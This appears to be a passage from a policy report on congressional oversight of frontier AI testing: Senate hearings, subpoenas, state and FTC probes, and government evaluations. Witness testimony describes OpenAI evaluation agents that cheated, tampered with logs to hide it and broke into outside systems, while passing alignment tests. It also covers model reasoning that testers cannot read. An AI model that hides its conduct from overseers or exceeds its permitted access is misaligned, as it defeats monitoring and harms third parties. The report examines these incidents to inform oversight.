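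OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but OpenAI's statement included no offer of a later date or another witness. Hawley's position as chairman had made no visible difference. He had also demanded documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October, the day after the hearing, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

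Five witnesses testified under oath at the Senate Homeland Security Committee's hearing *Rogue AI* (2026), but none worked for a frontier developer. Two of them head outside evaluators, Chris Painter at METR and Marius Hobbhahn at Apollo Research. The others were Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development.

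Painter gave the fullest account of the incident. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Those that joined the shared message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Painter added that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

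Most of this had been public for five weeks. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) gives the same number of messages, taken from the report that METR and Redwood researchers published on 26 August. That report also described the interference with logs more precisely, with small-scale faking of the agents' command records in about 7% of the transcripts. The total of 10,000 agents is a useful addition because it shows that the roughly 1,200 on the board were only about one in eight, but it probably comes from the same investigation.

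Painter might have been able to add more if a senator had asked about the excerpts from the agents' reasoning that OpenAI had kept out of the public report, or whether the subcommittee could read the researchers' private report in confidence. The press accounts mention no such question, and METR's agreement with OpenAI might have prevented Painter from answering it. In his written testimony, Painter stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed in AI systems (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026), but METR's own access to that information depended on OpenAI's consent.

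Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion, and no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. The senators therefore had no independent findings to compare with Painter's account.

Hobbhahn also relied partly on published material. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At the hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a way people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found reasoning that was partly not in English and not fully understandable.

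This was the question closest to safety testing among those that reporters recorded. If testers cannot read a model's reasoning, they lose one of the main ways to find out whether it is deceiving them. When asked how anyone could monitor such a model, Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable solution. Hobbhahn appears to have been referring to work that Apollo and OpenAI published in 2025, so the finding was not new, but Gallego's question drew out its importance in a way non-specialists could follow.

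Kokotajlo made the statement that most needed a follow-up. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he said that the models that attacked Hugging Face apparently had "reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations", which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Kokotajlo, 2026). If that is right, OpenAI's tests failed to predict serious misbehaviour, and legislators should put less trust in similar scores for other models. The word "apparently" suggests that Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI long before, was relying on someone else's account. A senator could have asked which evaluations he meant, what the scores were and how he knew. None of the press accounts reports that anyone did.

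Gaudette's testimony may have been newer to the senators. He described an attacker who used an AI system to find the industrial controls of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and try thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. His account is useful evidence about how people misuse AI, but it contains little about what developers find when they test their models.

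Much of the discussion concerned legislation. The day before, Hawley had announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design. Several Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about falling behind China. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the ranking member, argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, and Richard Blumenthal promoted a bill, co-sponsored with Hawley, that would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI systems. A chairman who disagreed with his own party on AI was more useful to the Democrats than the minority witness rule. Even so, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

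### Theatre and the public record

Hearings can include both political theatre and substantive questions. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, describes an earlier hearing at which the ranking member, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a clip from the film *The Matrix* to warn about a rogue AI army. Political scientists call this grandstanding. Members get five minutes each and know that a short video will reach far more people than the transcript, so a dramatic statement may serve them better than a technical question. At the same hearing, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran asked how automated AI research might lead to strategic surprise and, in thezvi's view, got a real answer.

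Testimony that repeats published information can also be worthwhile. The August report on the Hugging Face attack was long and technical, and some senators had probably not read it. Painter could explain it in person and correct misunderstandings. By the standard used here, the testimony was still mostly display, because it gave the senators little new information they could check. But it may have made some of them more willing to support a testing law.

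The better defence of hearings is that testimony can be used later. A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something important commits perjury, and investigators can compare the testimony with documents that surface years afterwards. Testimony can also help plaintiffs, because courts generally let them use a company's own statements against it. On 29 September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack, so an admission by Altman at the hearing the next day could have become evidence. Painter's description of OpenAI's conduct would be harder to use this way because he was not speaking for the company.

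This also gives a chief executive a good reason to stay away while lawsuits are pending. As a result, sworn testimony at voluntary hearings tends to come from people outside the company rather than from those who know most about its tests.

If Altman testifies at a later hearing, members will learn more from narrow questions than from asking whether OpenAI takes safety seriously. They could ask what risk rating the models in the July tests had under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, who approved it and when. OpenAI has so far not answered Casar's question about that rating. A sworn answer would be short enough for a five-minute round of questions and specific enough to check against the company's records, if a committee could obtain them.

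## Subpoenas and the power to compel documents

OpenAI broke no law when it withheld its logs from House Democrats, or when Sam Altman declined Senator Hawley's invitation to testify. A company that defies a congressional subpoena, however, risks prosecution or a court order. But the majority party controls almost every step of issuing and enforcing a subpoena, and a company willing to fight one can delay complying for months or years.

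### Who can issue a subpoena

House and Senate rules let committees subpoena witnesses and documents, and each committee decides how to use the power. *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, compares the rules for the Congress that ends in January 2027. Most House committees let the chair authorise a subpoena alone, often after consulting or notifying the ranking member. In the Senate, the chair usually needs the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. The table covers seven committees that could plausibly investigate AI companies, all of which can also authorise a subpoena by majority vote.

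| Committee | What the chair can do | Ranking member's role |
|---|---|---|
| House Oversight | Act alone | None in the committee's subpoena rule |
| House Energy and Commerce | Act alone | Notice beforehand; consultation 72 hours ahead if practicable |
| House Science | Act alone | Notice beforehand; consultation 24 hours ahead if practicable |
| House Judiciary | Act alone | Consultation and a draft copy at least a day ahead, except in an emergency |
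| Senate Homeland Security | Act alone | 72 hours' notice, unless the chair certifies that the matter is urgent |
| Senate Commerce | Act if the ranking member does not object | Can object within 72 hours and force a committee vote |
| Senate Judiciary | Act with the ranking member's agreement | Can withhold agreement and force a committee vote |

The majority normally has the votes to override a ranking member's objection to a subpoena, but the objection still delays the chair and forces hesitant majority members to take a position. Senate Homeland Security gave up this check when it let its Republican chairman, Rand Paul, issue subpoenas alone. Bloomberg Law reported that Senate Commerce was considering the same change, but Commerce's rule still lets the ranking member object.

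Once a chair decides to issue a subpoena, staff draft a list of the documents they want and can ask the chamber's lawyers to check it. The chair or a designated member signs the subpoena, and the committee serves it on the company, often through the company's lawyers. The deadline for documents doesn't have to fall on the day of a hearing. The committee and the company usually negotiate over which documents the company will send first, and the documents arrive in batches.

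Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) explains that House chairs can also order depositions, in which a member or a committee lawyer questions a witness in private. For safety tests, a deposition could be more useful than a hearing, because a lawyer could spend hours going through the logs with the engineer who ran an evaluation, while members at a hearing get five minutes each to question a chief executive. On the Senate Commerce Committee, the ranking member or an aide can take part in depositions, so the minority can ask its own questions.

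### What a developer can object to

A congressional investigation needs a valid legislative purpose, meaning it must relate to something Congress could legislate on. This is usually easy to show. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest at OpenAI. Its Republican chairman, James Comer, said the results would inform possible legislation and cited the committee's authority to investigate "any matter" at any time. The request was voluntary, but the same reasoning could support a subpoena.

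A subpoena for safety evaluations should be even easier to justify. Hawley's proposed liability law would let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. A developer's test results would be some of the best evidence of what it knew.

Companies generally cannot withhold documents from Congress because they contain trade secrets, but they can ask a committee to limit who sees them. In 2025, Senator Hawley demanded that AI companies hand over documents about chatbots and children. His letter, published in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), invited the companies to negotiate a confidentiality agreement for proprietary material. A company still has to trust the committee, because the Constitution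 protects members from lawsuits over what they disclose in official proceedings.

Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, is more contested. Committees have long maintained that they can decide whether to respect it, but the Supreme Court suggested in 2020 that people who receive congressional subpoenas keep this protection. Committees and recipients usually negotiate a settlement. A developer that has its lawyers run an incident investigation could claim privilege over much of the resulting record. Individual employees, but not companies, can also refuse to incriminate themselves.

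According to Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate*, a developer usually cannot ask a judge to block a subpoena in advance. The developer has to object to the committee, and if the committee overrules the objection, the developer must comply or risk contempt.

### Contempt and civil enforcement

Deliberately defying a congressional subpoena is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025) explains that, by long practice, the full House or Senate votes before a case goes to the Justice Department. The department can then decline to prosecute, as it did in 2024 after the House held Attorney General Merrick Garland in contempt.

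Even a successful prosecution may not produce the documents, because its main purpose is to punish the refusal. Mondaq's *Senate Unanimously Holds Corporate Executive in Contempt of Congress* notes that later cooperation does not undo the offence. The threat of prosecution is therefore most useful before a company refuses.

A civil lawsuit is a more direct way to get the documents. Under a law that covers private companies, the full Senate can direct its lawyers to ask a federal court in Washington to order a company to comply with a subpoena. The House has no equivalent law, but the same court has let House committees sue when the House authorised them to.

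Ralph de la Torre's case shows how long a determined executive can resist a subpoena. In July 2024 a Senate committee subpoenaed de la Torre, then the head of the bankrupt hospital company Steward Health Care. His lawyers objected, the chairman and ranking member overruled them, and he did not appear. The committee recommended prosecution and a civil suit, and the Senate unanimously held him in contempt. He then sued the committee, arguing that the subpoena violated his right against self-incrimination. More than two months after issuing the subpoena, the committee still had no testimony, despite support from both parties. A similar fight over test records could easily last longer than the model under investigation stays in use.

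### What the minority can do

Minority members can propose a subpoena but cannot issue one. House rules require a committee to deal with its members' requests to subpoena additional witnesses. When a committee meets to consider a subpoena, members can offer motions and amendments, as they can on a bill. The majority can reject them but may have to do so in a public vote.

Votes on subpoenas can be close. In February 2025, Republicans on House Oversight blocked a Democratic motion to subpoena Elon Musk by 20 votes to 19. That July, three Republicans on one of its subcommittees helped Democrats pass a motion to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, and Comer issued the subpoena in August. The Epstein motion succeeded because the case had already divided Republicans. AI safety divides them too, so a motion to subpoena OpenAI's test records might have had a chance on the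 right committee. Democrats do not appear to have forced a vote on such a motion.

Minority members can also benefit from the majority's subpoenas. Committee records belong to the House, and its members generally have access to them. On the Senate health committee, any member can ask for the information an investigation has obtained and require the chair to hold a private meeting about it. A minority member's staff might notice something in the documents that the chair missed. But the chair still decides what to ask for and when to accept less than the committee requested.

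Minority members can demand information on their own, but only from federal agencies. By law, an agency must provide information requested by any seven members of the House Oversight Committee or any five members of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. The courts have not settled whether members can enforce this requirement. Members might be able to use it to obtain evaluations held by the Commerce Department's testing center, but not records that only a developer has.

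### Senator Hawley's inquiry

In his 9 September letter to Altman, Hawley asked for much more than the House Democrats had in August. His 16 questions covered the testing environment, the models involved and how the agents reached the internet, according to MeriTalk. He wanted a complete timeline with timestamps, and an explanation of why OpenAI had continued its evaluations after early signs of trouble. He also asked about the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which the outside researchers had not examined. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), he also requested every incident since OpenAI's founding in which the company's agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

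Hawley requested source code, logs, communications, incident records, internal policies and OpenAI's agreements with the outside researchers, all by 1 October. These documents would have been more valuable than the answers because experts could have used them to check much of OpenAI's account themselves.

The records might also have helped to test Hawley's main accusation, that OpenAI knew its agents were exhibiting rogue behaviour and let the evaluations continue. MeriTalk points out that the outside researchers whose report Hawley cited had not determined when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour, which internal messages could show, along with who knew what.

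Hawley's letter had no more legal force than the one Blumenthal sent from the minority on the same day, but Hawley could seek a subpoena. Subcommittees of Senate Homeland Security can make their own subpoena rules, as long as they notify the full committee's chair and ranking member and normally wait two days before issuing a subpoena. Paul could also have issued one on his own for the full committee.

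In late September, OpenAI disclosed unexpected activity by its agents on several government websites, including some run by the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The Census Bureau falls within the remit of Hawley's subcommittee, so the disclosure weakened any argument OpenAI might have made that the subcommittee had no jurisdiction over its safety tests.

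There is no public sign that OpenAI produced the documents or that Hawley issued a subpoena, so he appears to have got no more out of OpenAI than the Democrats did. Either could still have happened, because companies often send material to committees privately and committees do not have to announce their subpoenas. At the hearing on 30 September, the day before the deadline, Hawley focused on his liability bill. Mother Jones had doubted from the start that OpenAI would comply, and saw the inquiry as a mild concession to growing opposition to the AI industry.

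Hawley could also have sought a subpoena for METR's copy of the outside researchers' private report to OpenAI. Organisations bound by confidentiality agreements sometimes welcome a "friendly" subpoena, because it gives them a legal reason to hand over documents they could not volunteer. But OpenAI might have sued to stop METR from complying, and METR might have worried that other developers would stop giving it access.

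### State and federal regulators

State attorneys general went further than Congress. In August 2026 Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection law. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Robertson, 2026), signed by the attorney general's chief counsel, contains 16 requests. It requires OpenAI to produce all documents on the July intrusion and the testing that led to it, and all materials on the unreleased model involved. It also covers OpenAI's policies for keeping evaluations safe and its records of other unauthorised intrusions by its models.

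Robertson's instructions would be a useful template for Congress. They required OpenAI to preserve relevant documents, provide earlier drafts and explain why any documents had been destroyed. If OpenAI withheld a document as privileged, it had to identify the document, its author and the reason. Investigators can use such a list to learn which documents exist, even when they cannot read them. Casar had no such list for the material that OpenAI withheld.

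Robertson also made a riskier request, for the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. The names could lead investigators to the best witnesses, but asking for them could also discourage employees from speaking up. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points to a letter in which 15 states asked OpenAI not to punish anyone for protected whistleblowing.

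In mid-September, Robertson said that Alabama still had not received everything it had subpoenaed, according to *Katherine Robertson* (Knowles, 2026). She was also the Republican nominee for attorney general, so she had a political interest in appearing tough on the company.

California served its own subpoena at the end of September as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and wider cybersecurity risks at OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena's subject but not its questions. OpenAI responded that it looked forward to providing information. If it refuses, the attorney general does not need a legislative vote to ask a state court to enforce the subpoena.

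In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and planned to subpoena other organisations later. It also says the FTC could compel the companies to testify before Congress, but this appears to be a mistake. The FTC can compel testimony for its own investigations and can ask a federal court to enforce its demands.

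Both regulators can therefore go to court more easily than a congressional committee can. But they are looking for violations of the laws they enforce, and might never ask whether an evaluation was well designed. They could also settle a case without publishing the records.

Members of Congress have no automatic right to see the documents the companies hand over. Federal law lets the FTC share confidential material with either chamber or one of its committees, after notifying the company that supplied it. A ranking member acting alone does not have the same access as a committee. California law generally bars officials from disclosing private business information obtained through an investigative subpoena, with exceptions such as court testimony.

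A committee could instead demand copies of everything OpenAI had given the regulators, though it would need its own subpoena if OpenAI did not consent. OpenAI could hardly object to the work of collecting the documents, since it would already have collected them.

### After 3 January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) gives them 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few races not yet counted. Committees usually adopt their rules in the first months of a new Congress, so some chairs may have to wait to issue subpoenas. The House can shorten the wait, as it did in January 2025 when it authorised the Judiciary Committee's chairman to reissue certain subpoenas before the committee had adopted its rules.

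House subpoenas may expire when a Congress ends, so new chairs normally reissue any they want to pursue. The Senate treats its business as continuing from one Congress to the next, but Hawley will lose his chairmanship. A Democratic successor could send OpenAI the same 16 questions with a subpoena, and might well have Hawley's support.

House Democrats have enough votes to hold a company in contempt and authorise a civil lawsuit to enforce a subpoena without Republican support. In the Senate, ending debate on an enforcement resolution normally takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least five Republicans. A criminal referral from either chamber would go to President Trump's Justice Department, which could ignore it. A civil suit by the House is therefore probably the most credible threat to a developer.

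*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks several technology investigations that Democrats have already announced. Many of the announcements in late November concerned the chipmaker Nvidia. After Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, promised a wide-ranging investigation of the company and the Commerce Department. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim also demanded answers, with Warren focusing on Nvidia's compliance with export controls. These inquiries could reveal a lot about chip sales but little about safety evaluations.

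*US senator readies AI safety hearings* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan intends to hold hearings on AI safety after auditors, at her request, got four chatbots to help plan attacks. The law firm WilmerHale also expects lawmakers to ask how developers test models before release and what evaluations the Commerce Department's center now carries out. This is a forecast for the firm's clients, not a commitment by any committee.

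Maria Cantwell, who wants federal agencies to lead the testing of frontier models, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. If the committee keeps its current rule, a Republican objection to one of her subpoenas would only lead to a vote that Democrats should win.

Republicans will lose the power to call hearings, choose most witnesses and issue subpoenas. But their party still controls the executive branch, an advantage Democrats lacked in 2025 and 2026. A Republican member may be able to get the government's test results by calling a friendly official. This will help much less with records that only the developers hold. If Hawley still wants OpenAI's logs in January, he will have to persuade a Democratic chair to demand them.

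## Government test results and closed briefings

The US government tests frontier models itself, so a member of Congress may be able to learn about them without information from a developer. Federal officials should be easier to press than companies, because Congress sets their budgets and can write their duties into law. During 2026, though, the administration classified part of its testing and stopped publishing most of the rest. Members of both parties objected in letters, and some watched frontier models at work in closed briefings.

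### What the government's testers see

By May 2026 every major American developer had voluntarily agreed to give CAISI early access to its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

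These results would be very useful to a legislator because they come from someone other than the developer and cover several companies, so a reader might be able to compare models. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. No law establishes the center. A bipartisan bill that would do so, and give it $20 million a year, twice its current budget, passed the House Science Committee unanimously in June. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million.

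An episode in June showed how little information Congress receives. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after negotiating privately with the company. According to a letter from five Democratic senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), the department first cited an undisclosed national security concern and later described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards.

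CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center's evaluations had little influence on the decision. To judge whether the shutdown was justified, a member of Congress would have needed both the jailbreak finding and the center's results, neither of which was public.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days earlier, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a new testing process with other officials.

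The agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for a model's hacking ability and choose a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a separate voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The order states that none of this creates a licensing requirement.

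Agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order neither mentions nor forbids sharing them with Congress. Committees keep their usual powers over the agencies, but no official has to send a member anything unless someone asks.

The benchmarks that the order classifies cover only cyber capabilities, while CAISI also tests whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons. The order does not classify the framework, which sets the terms on which companies hand over their models. The White House finished the framework by the start of August but chose not to release it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Fortune (2026) that this decision was "baffling".

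Without access to the framework, outsiders cannot tell which models the government has reviewed. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because Sam Altman mentioned it in an interview.

The order also affects which members of Congress are well placed to ask about test results. The House Science and Senate Commerce committees oversee CAISI, but the NSA answers mainly to the intelligence and armed services committees. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the intelligence committees informed of their activities, and those committees do most of their work in secret. A senior Democrat on one of them may therefore learn far more than other Democrats in the chamber. CISA answers to the homeland security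 committees but may have less to tell them, because the administration had cut its staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center.

### The halt to publication

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. The article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources and identifies Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials. The center kept testing models internally. The White House had also made it take down its announcement of the May agreements.

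The administration does not seem to have given a public reason for the halt. When asked, a White House spokeswoman said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting the American people. The security case for the halt has to be inferred from statements about related decisions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government test new models before the British institute received them. According to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which relays a Politico report, a senior official said the government wanted to examine the models and secure American systems first.

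The same reasoning could apply to publication. Publishing an assessment that shows a new model can break into a common type of software would inform attackers as well as defenders, who might need weeks to fix the flaw. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* adds that detailed hacking benchmarks could help malicious actors improve their own systems. These are sensible reasons to delay publishing some results.

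They fit poorly with what the center published and what it left out. In July, CAISI and the UK's AISI released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. So the halt was not complete, and the exception concerned hacking, the subject the order had classified. Yet Khanna (2026) cites reports that the center had dropped findings about propaganda and censorship, which seem to be of little use to an attacker, from its latest evaluations of Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, the center was supposed to publish such findings as appropriate.

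Some officials gave the Journal another explanation, saying that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing and that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Security and rivalry may both have played a part. The arrangements were confused. CNA reported in October that six months earlier the Commerce Secretary had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the center.

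By November the center's officials were reporting informally to a White House office. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* quotes critics who fear the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others hope being closer to the president will bring the center more money. If the critics are right, a legislator who obtained a finished assessment would also need earlier drafts to see whether anyone had softened it.

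### Letters from both parties

A Republican complained in June, though AP dates the first questions from Congress to August. At least six letters about government testing came after the order.

| Date in 2026 | From | To | Main request | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Sen. Ted Budd (Republican) | Cairncross and Kratsios | Let CAISI publish where possible | None |
| 3 August | Sens. Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Coons and Kelly (Democrats) | Three cabinet secretaries and three White House officials | Explain the rules for restricting models | 30 days after receipt |
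| 5 August | Sen. Jim Banks (Republican) | Treasury | Brief staff on oversight of unreleased models | 60 days |
| 13 August | Rep. Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Commerce | Justify the halt to publication | 1 September |
| 28 September | Sens. Warren and Blumenthal (Democrats) | Treasury | Explain the secret, voluntary tests | Not reported |
| 5 October | Sens. Warren and Blumenthal (Democrats) | Treasury, Commerce and others | Disclose contacts with companies and what the tests cover | 19 October |

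Senator Budd, from North Carolina, supported the order but argued that publishing findings helps researchers and shows businesses which Chinese models to avoid. In a letter published by his office (2026), he asked that CAISI continue its work and that the administration publish its research "to the extent possible". The letter contains no questions, so the two officials could ignore it without visibly failing to answer. Budd may have got a private hearing because he belongs to the president's party, but the center did not resume normal publication.

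The five Democrats asked nine detailed questions about the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so, which agencies decide, whether independent experts can join the benchmarking, and how a company can appeal. They asked mostly about rules rather than any model's results, which made their request hard to refuse on security grounds. They also asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. This format is good because it stops officials from classifying a whole answer because of one sensitive paragraph.

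Banks, an Indiana Republican, was more interested in unreleased models that developers use internally. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), published by his office, includes his questions about how well companies protect such models from theft and what information about them matters most for public safety. These questions address a real gap, since testing before release does nothing about a model that escapes during development. But Banks requested only a staff briefing, which need not leave a written record.

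Warren and Blumenthal went furthest, with an October letter on industry influence that *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported. *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* (Li), a fuller account in Chinese, gives the senators' version of how the order took shape. They wrote that in May, Cairncross's office had drafted a plan for a mandatory 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing with limited users. The plan would have let the government block a model that posed unacceptable risks. According to the senators, executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and the plan became voluntary. The senators also cited reports that the testing window fell from 90 days to 30 after Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk took their concerns to Trump.

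The senators asked for drafts of the order, records of meetings, and a 31-item questionnaire that Cairncross's office had reportedly sent to companies, with the companies' answers. The completed questionnaires may be the most valuable documents requested, because they could contain information about safety testing that the developers had never published. The senators also asked what the current tests measure, which benchmarks they use, and what happens when a model fails.

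No reply to any of the six letters appears to be public. The administration may have answered some privately, but there are signs that it did not give the senators what they wanted. The center was still not publishing in November. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, Warner, who had signed the August letter, complained in October that senators did not know whether the president's new AI chief would set safety standards or review advanced models. Warren and Blumenthal were still asking basic questions about the tests two months after the five senators had asked about them.

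Members of the minority can request information by letter, but they have little power to compel an answer. Warren, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, had called in June for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to testify about the order (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), but scheduling the hearing was up to the Republican chairman. In an August letter to Kratsios on another subject, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) wrote, "we lack the ability to compel you to be forthright via testimony".

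Letters from outside Congress were no more successful. On 9 September a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Trump to release the framework. Another group, Protect Democracy, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which anyone can use to request federal records, and received 132 pages within days. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything redacted except the names of a few officials. The lawsuit still has an advantage over the letters, because the government may eventually have to defend its redactions to a judge.

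### The seven-member and five-member rule

Section 2954 of title 5 of the US Code lets seven members of House Oversight or five members of Senate Homeland Security demand information from agencies. It dates from 1928, when Congress abolished more than a hundred routine agency reports and gave small groups of members a way to ask for information instead. The request must concern a matter within the committee's jurisdiction, and the agency "shall submit" the information. The statute has no exception for confidential material and no penalty for refusing.

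If an agency refuses, the members can sue, but courts have disagreed about whether a few legislators have standing, the legal right to bring such a case. In 2002 a federal judge in California ordered the Commerce Department to give House Democrats adjusted census figures. An appeals court later set that ruling aside as moot because the figures had been released through another case. In 2006 another judge in the same district dismissed a similar suit over Medicare cost estimates for lack of standing.

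The longest dispute began in 2017, when Democrats on House Oversight asked a federal agency for records about the federal building in Washington that Donald Trump's company leased for a hotel. They sued when the agency refused, and a district judge dismissed the case. In December 2020 a federal appeals court reversed the dismissal by two votes to one, reasoning that the statute gave the requesters a personal right to the information and that withholding it injured them. The Supreme Court agreed in 2023 to review that ruling, but the members dropped their suit and the Court vacated the ruling. The dispute ended after almost six years without a decision on whether the agency had to hand over the records.

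Senate Democrats used the rule again in July 2025 to demand the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. The department did not produce them by the senators' deadline. Congress forced the release that November by passing a law, which needed Republican votes.

No group of members appears to have used section 2954 to get information about AI testing. This is a little surprising, because Blumenthal sits on Senate Homeland Security, where Democrats had more than the five members needed for a request in 2026, and Khanna sits on House Oversight. A request would probably not have produced classified benchmarks quickly, if at all. But five senators could have asked the Commerce Department for a list of the models CAISI had tested, the dates, the subjects covered and the final reports. Refusing would have broken an explicit legal duty and embarrassed the department more than ignoring a letter.

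The rule may become less useful as testing moves into the White House, because it applies to executive agencies and the administration could argue that the president's own offices are not executive agencies. The rule would still cover records that stay with the Commerce Department or the NSA.

### Resolutions of inquiry

Any House member can introduce a resolution of inquiry, which asks the president or directs the head of a department to give the House factual information. It can cover documents the government already holds, but not opinions or a new investigation. The Senate has no equivalent procedure in regular use.

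The resolution goes to a committee, which has 14 legislative days to report it back. If the committee misses the deadline, a member can ask the full House to consider it, and the leadership cannot ignore the request. To avoid this, the majority usually has the committee meet and report the resolution with a recommendation against it. The minority then gets a public debate and often a recorded vote, but does not get the documents. Even a resolution that passes the House does not legally bind the executive, although departments have sometimes handed over material to avoid a vote.

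The majority can also suspend the procedure. In April 2025 House Republicans voted not to count the days until the end of September towards the deadline, which let them avoid votes on several Democratic inquiries.

There is no public sign that a member has introduced one of these resolutions about frontier AI testing. A resolution addressed to the Commerce Secretary could have requested any written instruction to stop publishing. Republicans on the committee would have had to choose between supporting the White House and Budd's request. This would have been mostly for show, but it could have shown Democrats which Republicans might help them with a subpoena.

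### The briefings of April and May

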